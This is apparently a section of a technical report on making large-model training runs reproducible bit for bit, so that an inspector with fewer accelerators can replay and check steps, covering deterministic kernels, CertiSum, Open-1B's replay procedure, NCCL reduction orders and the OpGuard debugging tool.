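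PaLM and LongCat-Flash show that developers can make an entire large run repeatable. LongCat-Flash is the stronger evidence because it combined expert, context, pipeline and data parallelism, each with its own communication. Meituan's report on LongCat-Flash mentions only matching losses, and runs with identical losses can still have slightly different weights. However, Meituan claims that losses match at any step of the run, which would be hard to achieve unless nearly every operation were deterministic.

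The software can also change during a months-long run, because an inspector replaying 100 steps needs only the version that produced them. If the developer installs updates only at checkpoints and archives each version, every segment has one fixed set of software.

The developer can test this during training, for example by repeating one step in every thousand from the same starting state and comparing the hashes of the results. This adds 0.1% to the computation. In the example run, where 1,000 steps take 2.8 hours, the test would usually reveal a new nondeterministic kernel the same day.

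The remaining burden is engineering. Meituan wrote its own kernels. A smaller developer might have to give up a fast public kernel, as people who follow vLLM's instructions do with FlashAttention-3. A new attention method may not have a fast deterministic kernel when a developer first wants to use it.

### What has to stay the same on a new layout

None of this lets an inspector with fewer accelerators reproduce the same bits, because each fixed order works for only one layout. To get the same bits on another layout, the run must first keep the same batches, random choices and rules for the loss and the experts.

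Data loaders such as MosaicML's can already keep the batches the same on another layout. PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) describes another such loader, Zephon, for PyTorch's large-model training library. Zephon prepares the data during training and delivers the same overall batch on any number of GPUs, as long as the recipe for mixing and processing the data stays fixed.

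The remaining problem is rounding. Researchers have tried to remove its effect either by adding numbers in the same order on every layout or by adding them exactly, so that the order doesn't matter.

### One order of addition for every layout

Thinking Machines developed batch-invariant kernels for running trained models. A server groups users' requests into batches, and the size of a batch can affect which kernel the software selects. The same question can therefore get different answers depending on how many other people are using the server. A batch-invariant kernel processes each row of a matrix the same way however many rows there are. It never splits a sum among several cores, even when a small batch leaves some cores idle.

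The idle cores make it slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a 61.5% overhead for the original version. LMSYS reduced this to about 34% in SGLang, its software for running models, partly by recording a sequence of GPU operations once and replaying it.

Batch-invariant kernels solve only part of the problem for training. In the forward pass, they make a token's result independent of the microbatch size and the number of replicas. But a weight's gradient is a sum over all the tokens in the batch, so processing each token the same way does not fix the order in which their contributions are added. The kernels also cannot prevent tensor parallelism from splitting a sum across accelerators.

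Zhang and colleagues handled tensor splits by using the same binary tree of additions on every layout. Their method, tree-based invariant kernels (TBIK), divides a long sum into tiles, adds neighboring tiles in pairs, then keeps adding the resulting totals in pairs until one is left.

In the earlier example with 2^24, 1, 1 and 1, the tree always computes (2^24 + 1) + (1 + 1), which gives 16,777,218 in 32-bit floating point. The layout changes only where each addition happens. A single GPU does all three additions. With two GPUs, each adds one pair, and then they add the two totals. With four GPUs, each starts with one number, and all the additions take place between GPUs.

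In the 400-billion-parameter example, a sum over 16,384 inputs is split into 64 tiles of 256 inputs each, so the tree has six levels. If eight accelerators share the sum, three levels are computed inside each accelerator and three between accelerators. If four accelerators share it, four levels are computed inside each and two between them.

NCCL's tree algorithm links the GPUs inside a server in a chain, so it cannot do the additions between GPUs. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote their own all-reduce. With eight ranks numbered from 0, ranks 0, 2, 4 and 6 first receive totals from ranks 1, 3, 5 and 7. Then ranks 0 and 4 receive totals from ranks 2 and 6. Finally, rank 0 receives the total from rank 4 and sends the result back down the tree.

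The method requires the number of GPUs in the tensor split to be a power of two, and each GPU must have the same number of tiles. The total number of tiles doesn't have to be a power of two. For example, a sum over 6,144 inputs has 24 tiles. If the kernel first adds each group of three tiles in sequence, eight totals are left, which one, two, four or eight GPUs can share equally.

### How well the tree works and what it costs

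Zhang and colleagues gave math problems to four language models with 7 to 32 billion weights, using up to 12 combinations of tensor split and batch size. With ordinary bfloat16 arithmetic, Qwen3-8B wrote 12 different answers to each competition problem, one for each combination. Batch-invariant kernels alone reduced this to about eight on average. With the tree added, all 12 combinations gave the same text, and the probabilities of the most likely tokens matched exactly.

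Generating text took 22% to 63% longer than with ordinary bfloat16. The batch-invariant kernels accounted for 10% to 33%, and the tree for another 5% to 30%. For large batches, the tree's matrix multiplication ran at 63% of the speed of NVIDIA's library, but only the layers whose sums are divided between GPUs require it. Zhang and colleagues expect further optimization to reduce the slowdown.

They also used the kernels in reinforcement learning, where one program generates text and another trains the model on it. The generating program split the model across four GPUs and the training program did not split its matrices, but both computed identical probabilities. This shows that the forward pass can match across layouts, but not that the training itself would, because the training program always used the same layout.

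An inspector would need the tree to cover the gradient sums too. In principle, the 2,048 sequences in each step of the example run could be the lowest level of an 11-level tree, but this would require a lot of memory. An inspector that processes the sequences one after another must keep up to one unfinished total per level. At 4 bytes per weight, each total takes 1.6 TB, so 11 take 17.6 TB.

A coarser tree would need less memory. Each group of 32 sequences could be added in order, as they were in the original replicas, leaving 64 totals to combine in six levels. The developer would need no extra totals within a replica, and the inspector could store its six totals in 9.6 TB of host memory, or 600 GB on each of its 16 servers.

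A fixed order does not guarantee the same bits on chips from different manufacturers. Rhyner and colleagues note that these chips round the intermediate results of low-precision multiplication differently. Both sides would therefore need compatible hardware, as well as kernels with the same tile sizes.

### Exact addition before CertiSum

Another way to remove the effect of order is to add the numbers exactly and round only once, when converting the total back to floating point. Every 32-bit floating-point number is a whole multiple of 2^−149 and smaller than 2^128. An integer of about 300 bits can therefore hold the exact sum of a million such numbers, counted in units of 2^−149.

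Numerical libraries have used this idea for years. ExBLAS (2015) accumulates sums in very long integers. ReproBLAS, which Ahrens, Demmel and Nguyen described in 2020, instead cuts each number into pieces at fixed positions so that the order of addition doesn't affect the result. Its sums are reproducible but not fully exact.

These libraries were designed mainly for scientific computing in 32-bit and 64-bit formats. Rhyner and colleagues report that exact matrix multiplication with ExBLAS takes up to 16 times as long as ordinary matrix multiplication. ExBLAS spends the extra time on every sum, including the many that ordinary arithmetic would have computed without rounding.

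### How CertiSum avoids most of the cost

CertiSum, which Rhyner and colleagues published in November 2026, takes advantage of those sums. It works with MXFP4, a 4-bit format in which blocks of 32 numbers share a scale. Accelerators multiply these numbers and add the products in 32-bit format. Because 4-bit numbers have so few significant bits, the 32-bit total can often hold the exact answer.

To check this, CertiSum writes the numbers in each row as whole multiples of a common unit. Suppose two rows contain (0.5, 3, 6) and (4, 1.5, 0.5), and every scale is 1. In units of ½, the rows are (1, 6, 12) and (8, 3, 1). In units of ¼, the products are 8, 18 and 12, and their sum is 38, or 9.5.

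If aₖ and bₖ are the whole numbers in the two rows, every possible order of addition is exact when

|a₁b₁| + |a₂b₂| + … + |aₙbₙ| < 2^24.

The 32-bit format can represent every whole number up to this limit, and no subtotal can be larger than the sum of the absolute values, so no subtotal needs rounding. The unit must also be neither too large nor too small for the 32-bit format. Checking only the final total would not be enough. For example, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 equals 1, but 32-bit arithmetic that adds from left to right rounds the first subtotal and gives 0.

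The largest whole number in a block with the smallest scale is 12, so if every block in a row has the same scale, no product is larger than 144, and any sum of up to 116,508 products fits in 24 bits and is exact. If the scales in a row differ by a factor of 16, a product can be as large as 2,304, and only sums of up to 7,281 products are guaranteed to be exact. In a 200-step test on an 8-billion-parameter model, 24 bits were enough for 99.2% of matrix multiplication outputs.

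### Checking the condition cheaply

Adding up the absolute products for every output would take as much work as the multiplication itself. CertiSum instead calculates three statistics for each row when it converts the numbers to 4-bit format: the sum of the absolute values (L), the largest absolute value (M) and the sum of the squares (Q). The sum of the absolute products cannot exceed the smallest of these three numbers:

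Lₐ × M_b, Mₐ × L_b and √(Qₐ × Q_b)

In the example, these are 152, 144 and about 116. The estimate is loose, since the true sum of the absolute products is 38, but it is so far below 2^24 that CertiSum can accept the ordinary result. The statistics for one row can be reused for every output that uses that row.

If this test fails, CertiSum applies the same formulas to blocks of 32 numbers. If that also fails, it can compute the sum of the absolute products directly with a second 4-bit multiplication.

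An output that fails every test may still be correct, but CertiSum recomputes it exactly. It can do this in three ways:

- It can split the sum into pieces short enough to pass the test, then add the pieces as whole numbers.
- It can add the products in 64-bit floating point, after checking that the total stays below 2^53.
- If neither is possible, it can use a long integer, as ExBLAS does.

Fewer than 1% of the outputs that used the ordinary route in the forward pass needed this repair. However, attention and nearly all weight-gradient multiplications rarely pass the test, so CertiSum sends them straight to slower exact kernels. These kernels perform 46% to 68% of the arithmetic in matrix multiplications.

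The guarantee also depends on the chip. Accelerators typically line up several products and add them in a circuit of limited width. If that circuit keeps fewer than 24 bits, it can lose digits even when the result would fit in 32-bit format. Rhyner and colleagues therefore say users must check this for each kernel and chip type.

### Keeping the sum exact between accelerators

CertiSum keeps each accelerator's subtotal as an exact value in a common unit and rounds only after adding all the subtotals, so the result does not depend on how many accelerators shared the sum. If the accelerators rounded their subtotals before combining them, the result could depend on that number even if each accelerator added its own part exactly.

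Because CertiSum fixes its blocks by position in the whole tensor, no boundary between accelerators can fall inside a block. The 96-number row from the earlier example could be divided into three parts of 32, but not into two parts of 48. Boundaries between microbatches can't fall inside a block either, because the blocks for weight gradients run across tokens. If a block included tokens from two microbatches, the software could not set the block's scale until it had processed the second microbatch.

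In attention, CertiSum uses a fixed reference for each query instead of rescaling the running totals whenever a larger score appears. It computes the sums in the numerator and denominator of the weighted average exactly, and rounds only after dividing.

A few calculations outside these multiplications can still cause a mismatch. The gradient norm and the sum over a divided vocabulary must be exact or follow the same order on every layout. The software must also divide the loss by the number of tokens only once, after combining the subtotals from all accelerators. If each accelerator divides its own subtotal by 3, for example, it rounds before the subtotals are combined.

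### What the CertiSum tests covered

Rhyner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a dense model with 8 billion weights, for 200 steps on AMD MI350X GPUs. Every 40 steps they saved a checkpoint and changed the layout, going from one GPU to four replicas, then a two-way context split, a four-way tensor split and finally two replicas. Each step processed four sequences of 4,096 tokens.

At all 200 steps, CertiSum gave exactly the same loss as an uninterrupted run on one GPU, and the weights and optimizer values at the checkpoints matched bit for bit. This held for both web text and computer code. A version with the same structure but ordinary rounding diverged at step 41, the first step after a change of layout. Its loss eventually differed from that of its own one-GPU run by up to 4.2%.

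Changing the number of replicas and the context split did change how sums were divided. Rhyner and colleagues do not say whether the four-way tensor split also did so in this test. In a separate comparison, training the model with a four-way instead of a two-way tensor split changed the results with ordinary MXFP4 arithmetic but not with CertiSum.

Another test compared AMD's MI350X with NVIDIA's GB200. CertiSum produced identical training states on both, with one GPU and with four. With each manufacturer's standard software, the losses differed from the start, typically by about 1% and at one point by 20%. The four-GPU runs divided the outputs between GPUs but did not split any sum across them, so the test does not show that exact subtotals combine correctly on both types of hardware. Making the rest of the calculation agree also required giving both chips the same lookup tables for some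 functions and controlling how exponentials were rounded.

No test used pipeline parallelism, expert parallelism or more than four GPUs. Pipeline parallelism may be easier to add because it mostly doesn't split up sums. Expert parallelism would require the software to form the same blocks of tokens for each expert on every layout, even though the number of tokens an expert receives changes at every step. If an expert's tokens from two microbatches had to share a block, the problem described above would arise.

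### What CertiSum costs

The table shows how CertiSum changed the time for a training step on MI350X GPUs, for the larger inputs tested. A minus sign means the step was faster with CertiSum.

| Layout | 8 billion weights, against ordinary MXFP4 | 8 billion weights, against bfloat16 | 14 billion weights, against ordinary MXFP4 | 14 billion weights, against bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU | +57% | −12% | Out of memory | Out of memory |
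| Two-way tensor split | +20% | −10% | +40% | −5% |
| Four-way tensor split | +12% | −12% | +38% | 0% |
| Two-way context split | +27% | −6% | +54% | −14% |
| Four-way context split | +39% | −9% | +60% | −9% |
| Four replicas | +16% | −3% | +31% | −11% |

Across the three models tested, the overhead over ordinary MXFP4 was 11.8% to 60.5% for these larger inputs and 15.4% to 77.3% for smaller ones. Steps took 16% to 22% longer on computer code than on web text, mostly because CertiSum had to do more checking and exact computation.

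Whether CertiSum slows training depends on which number format the developer would otherwise use. A developer that uses bfloat16 could switch to CertiSum and usually train a little faster, if 4-bit training gives a good enough model. A developer that already uses MXFP4 would lose much of the speed it gained by leaving bfloat16. If the overhead were the same in the example run, it would equal the work of 970 to 5,000 additional accelerators, while the inspector has only 128. Shavit's estimate that developers would accept 1% overhead far more readily than 20% suggests that few would choose CertiSum solely to help the inspector.

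The inspector cannot use CertiSum to check a run that used ordinary arithmetic, because the inspector would get exactly rounded sums while the record would contain the original rounding errors. The developer has to use CertiSum from the start of the run, or at least from the start of every segment that the inspector might check.

CertiSum is also less suited to more precise formats. Rhyner and colleagues expect a version for 8-bit numbers to pass the quick test less often. In bfloat16, few long sums would pass, because the product of two numbers can need 16 of the 24 available bits and the numbers in a row can differ enormously in size. A developer that trains in bfloat16 would have to do nearly all its additions by the slow exact route.

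### Recording rounding decisions

Another way to make two slightly different 64-bit results round to the same 32-bit number is to record the developer's rounding decisions, as Srivastava and colleagues do. Suppose one order of addition gives a result just below 2^24 + 1 and another gives a result just above it. The 32-bit format has no number between 2^24 and 2^24 + 2, so the first result rounds down to 2^24 and the second rounds up to 2^24 + 2. The inspector follows the developer's recorded decision, so both end up with the same 32-bit number.

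The method was tested on different types of GPU, not on different layouts. It could work for layouts too, because changing the order of addition also changes only the last few bits of a 64-bit result. The accelerators would have to keep their subtotals in 64-bit format until they had combined them. This would double the data they exchange compared with sending 32-bit subtotals, and quadruple it compared with sending bfloat16.

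The arithmetic would add more overhead for a large model, because an H200 multiplies matrices about 15 times faster in bfloat16 than in 64-bit format. A faster version could compute in 32-bit format and round to bfloat16, but many more results would then be close to a rounding boundary.

For a rough estimate, suppose that adding in two different orders typically gives results that differ by four units in the last binary place, and that each of the example run's 128 layers rounds 16,384 numbers for each of the 8.4 million tokens in a step. After rounding from 64-bit to 32-bit, about one in 134 million numbers would still differ, or 130,000 per step. After rounding from 32-bit to bfloat16, about one in 16,000 would still differ, or a billion per step.

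The developer cannot know in advance which numbers the inspector will round differently, so it would have to record every number near a rounding boundary, more than a billion entries per step. The inspector can check that its own result is close to the boundary before it accepts an entry. But that many entries would give a dishonest developer far more room to influence the weights than the 20 to 25 corrections in the published tests.

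## Can the inspector imitate the original cluster on fewer devices?

An inspector can imitate a larger cluster bit for bit if the cluster added its numbers in a fixed order that the inspector knows. The inspector does each original rank's work in turn, then adds the results in the original order. The published systems described below do this only for data parallelism. The most complete is Open-1B, a language model trained on 48 accelerators in a way that lets a single device replay any step.

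CertiSum and TBIK give the same bits on every layout. With imitation, the result still depends on the layout, so the inspector copies the layout of the original run. The developer can therefore keep using arithmetic that rounds after every addition.

### Virtual ranks

A virtual rank is a rank of the original cluster whose work the inspector performs in turn on fewer devices. Suppose four ranks again have gradients of 2^24, 1, 1 and 1 for some weight, and the cluster adds them in pairs to get 16,777,218. An inspector with one accelerator loads the first rank's data and random-number state, computes its gradient and saves it, then does the same for the other three. If it adds the saved gradients in the same pairs, it also gets 16,777,218, whereas a running total in rank order would give 16,777,216.

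In the example run, the inspector's 128 accelerators act as each of the 64 replicas in turn. Every matrix keeps its original shape, and the tensor and pipeline splits stay the same, so only the sum over replicas has to be handled differently. The inspector can send all 2,048 microbatches through the pipeline in one stream, which takes 439 seconds per step, instead of 640 if the pipeline empties between replicas. Each pipeline stage has to start a new total after every 32 microbatches, because that is where one replica's share ends.

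These totals take up 1.6 TB each, and the original order of addition determines how many the inspector must keep at once.

### EasyScale

*EasyScale* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) used an early version of virtual ranks. It was designed to let training jobs borrow idle GPUs from a cluster that ran finished models, and return them within seconds when demand rose. The trained model was meant to come out the same even though the number of GPUs changed during training.

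EasyScale turns each original worker into a thread, and the threads on one GPU take turns within every training step. Running the workers at the same time as separate processes would waste memory, because each process needs about 750 MB before it loads any part of a model. Sixteen processes would use 12 GB of a 16 GB GPU.

The GPU switches from one thread to the next after the backward pass, when it no longer needs the activations. All replicas have the same weights and optimizer values, so the threads share one copy. Only their gradients differ, and the GPU copies each thread's gradients to host memory while the next thread computes. Switching slowed training by 1% at most.

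The threads alone did not give identical results after a restart, because of PyTorch's gradient buckets. PyTorch first fills the buckets based on the order of the layers, then rearranges them after one step based on the order the gradients arrived in. A restarted job returns to the initial arrangement, so its first step can put a gradient in a different position, where the ring starts the sum at a different rank. EasyScale therefore stores the bucket arrangement in the checkpoint and rebuilds the buckets before training resumes. It also gives each thread a permanent rank number for communication.

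Li and colleagues trained eight models with four threads each. Every model ran for 100 steps on four V100 GPUs, then 100 on two V100s, then 100 on one V100 and two older P100s. As a baseline, ordinary PyTorch trained the same models on four V100s throughout. With the recorded buckets, the losses stayed identical to the baseline's when the number of GPUs fell from four to two. Without the buckets, the losses differed from that change onward.

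The stage with mixed GPUs also required kernels that work the same way on both types. These kernels added less than 1% overhead for four of the models, but an average of 236% for the other four, which rely on convolutions (an operation common in image models).

The published comparison covers losses rather than weights, so it could miss very small differences. EasyScale also handles only data parallelism, with a complete copy of the model on every GPU.

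### Open-1B

In September 2026, Gensyn released Open-1B, a model with 1.61 billion weights. Donaghy and colleagues trained it on 400 billion tokens, using 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs for 28 days. The release includes software for replaying any of the 80,957 training steps on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple GPU or an ordinary processor.

The cluster had six servers with eight GPUs each. Each server was one model replica and used sharded data parallelism. For most of the run, each GPU processed six microbatches of four sequences per step, which makes 48 × 6 × 4 = 1,152 sequences. The cluster added their gradients at three levels:

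- Each GPU added the gradients of its six microbatches.
- Each server added the gradients of its eight GPUs.
- The cluster added the gradients of the six servers.

A replay has to use the same data and repeat the order of addition at every level. It also needs kernels that give the same bits on different hardware, which Gensyn's RepOps library provides. RepOps adds in the same order on all hardware, rounds each multiplication before the addition that follows it, and treats numbers very close to zero as zero because Apple's GPUs do. It calculates each random number from the seed and the number's position, so the result doesn't depend on how the work is divided.

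Many of Open-1B's sums involve no rounding. Most of its matrix multiplications use 8-bit integers and add the products as 32-bit integers, so the total is the same in any order.

### One stream of data for every layout

Open-1B's loader defines a single stream of text for the whole run before dividing it among the ranks, so that the batches stay the same on any number of ranks.

Random-number generators determine which source (such as web pages or code) supplies the next document, the reading order of each source's files, and the reading order of the documents in each file. None of this depends on the number of GPUs. The loader joins the documents end to end and cuts the stream into windows of 4,097 tokens. Each window supplies 4,096 input tokens and the correct next token for each.

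The loader then assigns one window to each rank in turn, returning to rank 0 after the last rank. With 48 ranks, window 30 goes to rank 30. With eight ranks, it would go to rank 6, because the first 24 windows fill three rounds. The step uses the same windows either way, but the ranks group them differently. A replay on one device therefore keeps 48 virtual ranks, so that every window stays in its original microbatch.

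### Replaying one step

To replay a step from the main part of the run, the device does the following:

1. For virtual rank 0, it computes the gradient of each of the six microbatches, multiplies each gradient by 1/6, and adds them in order.
2. It does the same for ranks 1 to 7, adding each rank's gradient to a running total for the first server.
3. It multiplies that total by 1/8 and passes it to a procedure called TreeFold, which combines the servers' gradients.
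4. It repeats these steps for the other five servers.
5. It takes the final sum from TreeFold and multiplies it by 1/6.
6. It runs the optimizer and compares a hash of the new state with the published one.

The running total in the second step matches the cluster's result only because Donaghy and colleagues replaced NCCL's reduce-scatter. When a single device added the same gradients, its result differed from NCCL's by about one part in 100 billion, which is enough to change a hash.

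Their replacement exchanges the data first and adds afterwards. Each GPU in a server is responsible for an eighth of the weights. It receives the gradients for those weights from the other seven GPUs, then adds all eight contributions in rank order, from 0 to 7. The exchange only moves numbers, so the network's layout and timing can't affect the sum.

The multiplication by 1/6 can also give different results on different devices if the software writes it as a division by 6. An ordinary processor carries out the division, but NVIDIA's software multiplies by a rounded value of 1/6. With three decimal digits, for example, 2 ÷ 6 gives 0.333, while 2 × 0.167 gives 0.334. Open-1B's software therefore multiplies by the same stored number on every device. The multiplication by 1/8 doesn't have this problem because 1/8 has an exact binary form.

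### TreeFold

The cluster added the six servers' gradients in pairs, then added the pairs' totals. TreeFold follows the same order without storing all six gradients. It keeps a stack of unfinished totals and combines the top two whenever they cover the same number of servers. In the table, g0 to g5 are the gradients of servers 0 to 5.

| Gradient that arrives | What TreeFold does | What remains on the stack |
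|---|---|---|
| g0 | Keeps it | g0 |
| g1 | Adds it to g0 | g0 + g1 |
| g2 | Keeps it | g0 + g1; g2 |
| g3 | Adds it to g2, then adds the two pairs | (g0 + g1) + (g2 + g3) |
| g4 | Keeps it | (g0 + g1) + (g2 + g3); g4 |
| g5 | Adds it to g4 | (g0 + g1) + (g2 + g3); g4 + g5 |
| None left | Adds what remains | ((g0 + g1) + (g2 + g3)) + (g4 + g5) |

If g0 is 2^24 and the other five are 1, this order gives 16,777,220 in 32-bit floating point. Adding from left to right would give 16,777,216.

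The procedure works like carrying in binary counting. Six is 110 in binary, and its two 1s correspond to the two totals left at the end, one for four servers and one for two. Seven servers would leave three totals, and the order of the last two additions would matter. The paper describes that order inconsistently, so anyone rewriting TreeFold for such a cluster would have to check the released code.

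At 4 bytes per weight, a full gradient for Open-1B takes 6.4 GB. TreeFold moves waiting totals to disk and keeps in memory only the two numbers it is adding, so an ordinary computer can do the work.

### What Open-1B's reproducibility cost

Donaghy and colleagues measured the overhead on one to six servers by training the same model design with ordinary PyTorch in bfloat16. The speeds in the table exclude hashing time.

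| Servers | PyTorch, tokens per second | Open-1B, tokens per second | Open-1B's slowdown | Slowdown of the all-reduce alone | Hashing's share of each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288,000 | 42,100 | 6.8 times | Not needed | 4.9% |
| 2 | 534,000 | 82,700 | 6.5 times | 1.13 times | 9.3% |
| 4 | 923,000 | 159,700 | 5.8 times | 1.59 times | 16.7% |
| 6 | 1,136,000 | 217,500 | 5.2 times | 3.54 times | 21.4% |

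The overall slowdown shrinks as servers are added, mainly because PyTorch spends a growing share of its time waiting for a slow network. Part of Open-1B's speed comes from its 8-bit arithmetic, but its final loss was about 0.2 higher than that of the bfloat16 version. When both systems used bfloat16, the reproducible version was 12.2 times slower on one server and 8.8 times slower on six.

Hashing the training state took about six seconds per step, regardless of the number of servers. With hashing included, the six servers processed 169,400 tokens per second, 6.7 times slower than PyTorch. The GPUs had to copy the state to host memory first, and Donaghy and colleagues expect to avoid nearly all of this delay by hashing on the GPUs instead. A developer could also hash less often, but would then have fewer points for comparison.

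The all-reduce became slower because each server sent its whole gradient in every round, whereas in a ring each server sends one small piece at a time. Pairing also works poorly with six servers, because four form a complete tree and the other two have to join it afterwards. Combining the gradients took 2.6 seconds of a 22-second step.

The RepOps kernels therefore caused most of the slowdown. An inspector with the same type of GPU as the developer would not need kernels that also produce identical results on Apple's chips. The developer could use deterministic NVIDIA kernels, which can be as little as 2% slower, and adopt only Open-1B's fixed order of communication. But ordinary PyTorch finished a step in about four seconds on the same six servers. At that speed, 2.6 seconds of communication would be a serious delay, so the developer would also need a faster network or a more efficient all-reduce.

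### What one auditor can check

At the speed measured on one server, a single H100 would take about 15 minutes to replay a step from the main part of the run. Open-1B has a checkpoint every 100 steps, so reaching and checking a randomly chosen step would take about 12 hours on average. Replaying the entire run would take nearly two and a half years, so the work would have to be shared among many auditors.

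Open-1B used none of the tensor, pipeline, context or expert parallelism that a larger run might need, so each GPU computed whole layers on its own data. RepOps is also proprietary, so rival governments would want to examine its code or write their own version, which would have to round in exactly the same places.

Donaghy and colleagues compared hashes when their cluster repeated steps after restarts, but they report no results from replays on a single device. The design gives good reason to expect that such replays would match, and outsiders can test this with the released software.

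### Why a ring is harder to imitate than a tree

Open-1B's developers chose an order for adding gradients that one device could follow easily. Most developers use NCCL, which often adds gradients in a ring, so the sum for each piece of the gradient array starts at a different rank. An inspector that works through the ranks in order will therefore compute some gradients before it can add them.

The table shows what an inspector has to do for four ranks, A to D.

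| Piece | Original order | After computing A | After computing B | After computing C | After computing D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A, B, C, D | Start with A | Add B | Add C | Add D |
| Second | B, C, D, A | Store A | Start with B | Add C | Add D, then A |
| Third | C, D, A, B | Store A | Store B | Start with C | Add D, then A, then B |
| Fourth | D, A, B, C | Store A | Store B | Store C | Start with D, then add A, B and C |

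The inspector has to store six pieces, each a quarter of a gradient, or one and a half full gradients in total. For N ranks, it has to store (N − 1)/2 full gradients. It can't save space by adding the pieces together in advance, because that would change how the additions are grouped.

Alternatively, the inspector can compute the early gradients twice. On the first pass through the ranks, it adds only the contributions that are next in order, and on the second it adds the ones it skipped. This needs almost no extra storage but nearly doubles the time.

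For the example run with 64 replicas, the options compare as follows. The storage column excludes the gradient that the inspector is currently computing.

| Original order of addition | Storage | Time per step |
|---|---|---|
| One replica after another | 1.6 TB | 439 seconds |
| In pairs | 9.6 TB | 439 seconds |
| Ring, storing early gradients | 52 TB | 439 seconds, plus time to write and read the data |
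| Ring, computing gradients twice | 1.6 TB | About 870 seconds |

Storing 52 TB across the inspector's 16 servers would take 3.3 TB on each, which would fit on their disks but probably not in their memory. This makes a ring harder to imitate than a tree, but still feasible.

The inspector also has to know which ring the cluster used. According to Hu and colleagues, NCCL sets up its rings and trees when a job starts and reuses them for every collective, so the developer could record them once each time the job starts. The developer would also have to record the gradient buckets, and the algorithm and number of channels NCCL used for each collective.

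Inspectors are likely to encounter rings often. *SpCCL* (2026) reports that on the Perlmutter supercomputer, a ring all-reduce was faster than a tree for arrays of 50 and 512 MB. The communication library there offered only a ring for reduce-scatter. AMD and vLLM also recommend a ring setting for repeatable runs, but a ring's reduction order is the hardest to reproduce on a smaller cluster.

NCCL's tree algorithm is simpler to imitate within a server, where the sum passes along a chain and the inspector needs only one running total. Between servers, NCCL uses two trees. Hu and colleagues explain that the second tree mirrors the first if the number of servers is even, and is the first shifted by one place if the number is odd. An inspector who knows how NCCL numbered the servers can therefore work out both trees.

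A developer who wants to make inspection easy could instead have the accelerators exchange gradients first and then add them in rank order, as Open-1B does within each server. The inspector could then keep a single running total. With 64 replicas, each accelerator would send 63/64 of its gradients to others, the same amount as in a ring reduce-scatter. However, each would need extra memory for the pieces it receives, and the network would have to handle more separate messages.

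### What tensor parallelism would require

An inspector that cannot keep the original 8-way tensor split has a harder task, because one accelerator may have to act as all eight ranks that shared each matrix.

Data-parallel ranks work independently until the end of the backward pass, so the inspector can run each rank to that point before starting the next. Tensor-parallel ranks exchange partial sums inside every layer, so the inspector would have to switch between virtual ranks 512 times per microbatch in the example model. EasyScale and Open-1B do not switch between ranks inside a layer.

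To match the original bits, the inspector would have to:

- multiply matrices of the original local shapes, using eight separate multiplications where one large one would be more convenient
- use the same kernels, which in practice means the same type of accelerator and the same software versions
- round each partial sum where the original rank rounded it, for example to bfloat16 before sending it
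- add the eight partial sums in the original order.

The same rules apply to other sums that the split divides, such as the sum over the vocabulary in the loss. Even multiplications whose sums are not divided must keep their original shapes to run with the same kernels.

Memory would not be a serious obstacle. For a microbatch of 4,096 tokens and a layer 16,384 numbers wide, each rank's partial result takes 134 MB in bfloat16, so all eight take about 1.1 GB. The inspector can discard them once it has added them. Since it has all eight at once, it can add them in the order a ring all-reduce would, without storing anything for later or computing anything twice. The main task is writing software that runs the virtual ranks layer by layer.

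### What a network switch hides

Some clusters use NVIDIA's SHARP technology to add numbers in their network switches, so software on the accelerators cannot record the partial sums. The inspector would need to know the order of addition, the precision of the switch's intermediate totals, and how multiple switches divide a sum.

The developer could avoid the problem by turning SHARP off, which would slow communication. Otherwise, someone could test the switches by sending them chosen numbers. For example, giving four ranks the values 2^24, 1, 1 and 1 in different arrangements would help show which numbers the switch adds first. *HAWKEYE* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) used similar tests to reproduce NVIDIA GPUs' matrix multiplications exactly on ordinary processors.

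### Finding the first difference

An inspector who imitates thousands of ranks will probably make mistakes at first. A hash of the state after 100 steps shows that something went wrong, but not where. ByteDance's OpGuard, the debugging tool that Zhou and colleagues describe, can locate the first operation whose result differs.

OpGuard compares two runs at operator boundaries, where one part of the model passes a tensor to the next. These include the inputs and outputs of an attention block or a normalization layer. Two correct programs may use different kernels inside a block, but they should produce the same tensor at its boundary.

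A short trial of both runs identifies the boundaries they share. OpGuard then runs each job and records a 32-bit fingerprint of every tensor that crosses one of these boundaries. It matches the two logs, allowing for small differences in the order of operations, and looks for the first pair of fingerprints that differ. Everything before that point is identical, so engineers can focus on one operation.

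In one run on about a thousand GPUs, an alert came after more than 3,000 steps. Engineers spent five days repeating experiments without finding the cause, a kernel that occasionally corrupted a few numbers in the embedding gradients. Zhou and colleagues estimate that finding it with OpGuard took 15 minutes.

ByteDance has used OpGuard on jobs with up to 512 accelerators. Checking every boundary made jobs take 1.8 to 1.95 times as long. Skipping checks on operations that engineers already trusted reduced this to 1.25 to 1.45 times. Saving every tensor in full would have made jobs about 3,000 times slower.

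A difference between the two runs is meaningful only if both do the same arithmetic, so Zhou and colleagues fix some sources of variation and deliberately leave others alone.

| Source of variation | Does OpGuard fix it? | What a remaining difference suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers and data order | Yes | The runs used different data or settings |
| Kernels in standard libraries | Yes | The versions or settings differ, or the library has a bug |
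| Order of addition in collectives | Yes | The hardware is faulty |
| Custom kernels and the timing of threads | No | The custom code has a bug |

An inspector would want to address the last row before the run begins, because if a custom kernel's results depend on timing, an honest developer's replay can fail, and the inspector could not easily tell this from cheating.

OpGuard's fingerprints are also unsuitable as evidence against a dishonest developer. Each bit of a fingerprint records whether an odd or even number of the tensor's 32-bit words have a 1 in that position. Changing any single bit of the tensor changes the fingerprint, but swapping two rows doesn't, and a developer could easily construct a false tensor with the right fingerprint. An inspector could keep the method of comparing boundaries but use secure hashes instead of these fingerprints.

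### Does OpGuard work across layouts?

Engineers at ByteDance often use OpGuard on fewer machines than the original job used, as they did for 12 of the 20 production failures that Zhou and colleagues list. They repeat both the suspect run and the reference run from the same checkpoint, so the smaller cluster does not have to reproduce the larger cluster's results bit for bit. Zhou and colleagues say that runs with different orders of addition should not be compared. They also warn that a smaller run can hide a problem because it uses memory differently, changes the timing of operations, or leaves out a faulty machine.

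OpGuard has a mode for comparing different tensor splits, which Zhou and colleagues call a tensor-parallel simulator. It keeps the settings of a split run but makes every rank perform the whole calculation. Collectives still run but don't change any numbers, and the vocabulary padding and random numbers match those of an unsplit run. The training results are then bit-for-bit identical to those of an unsplit run.

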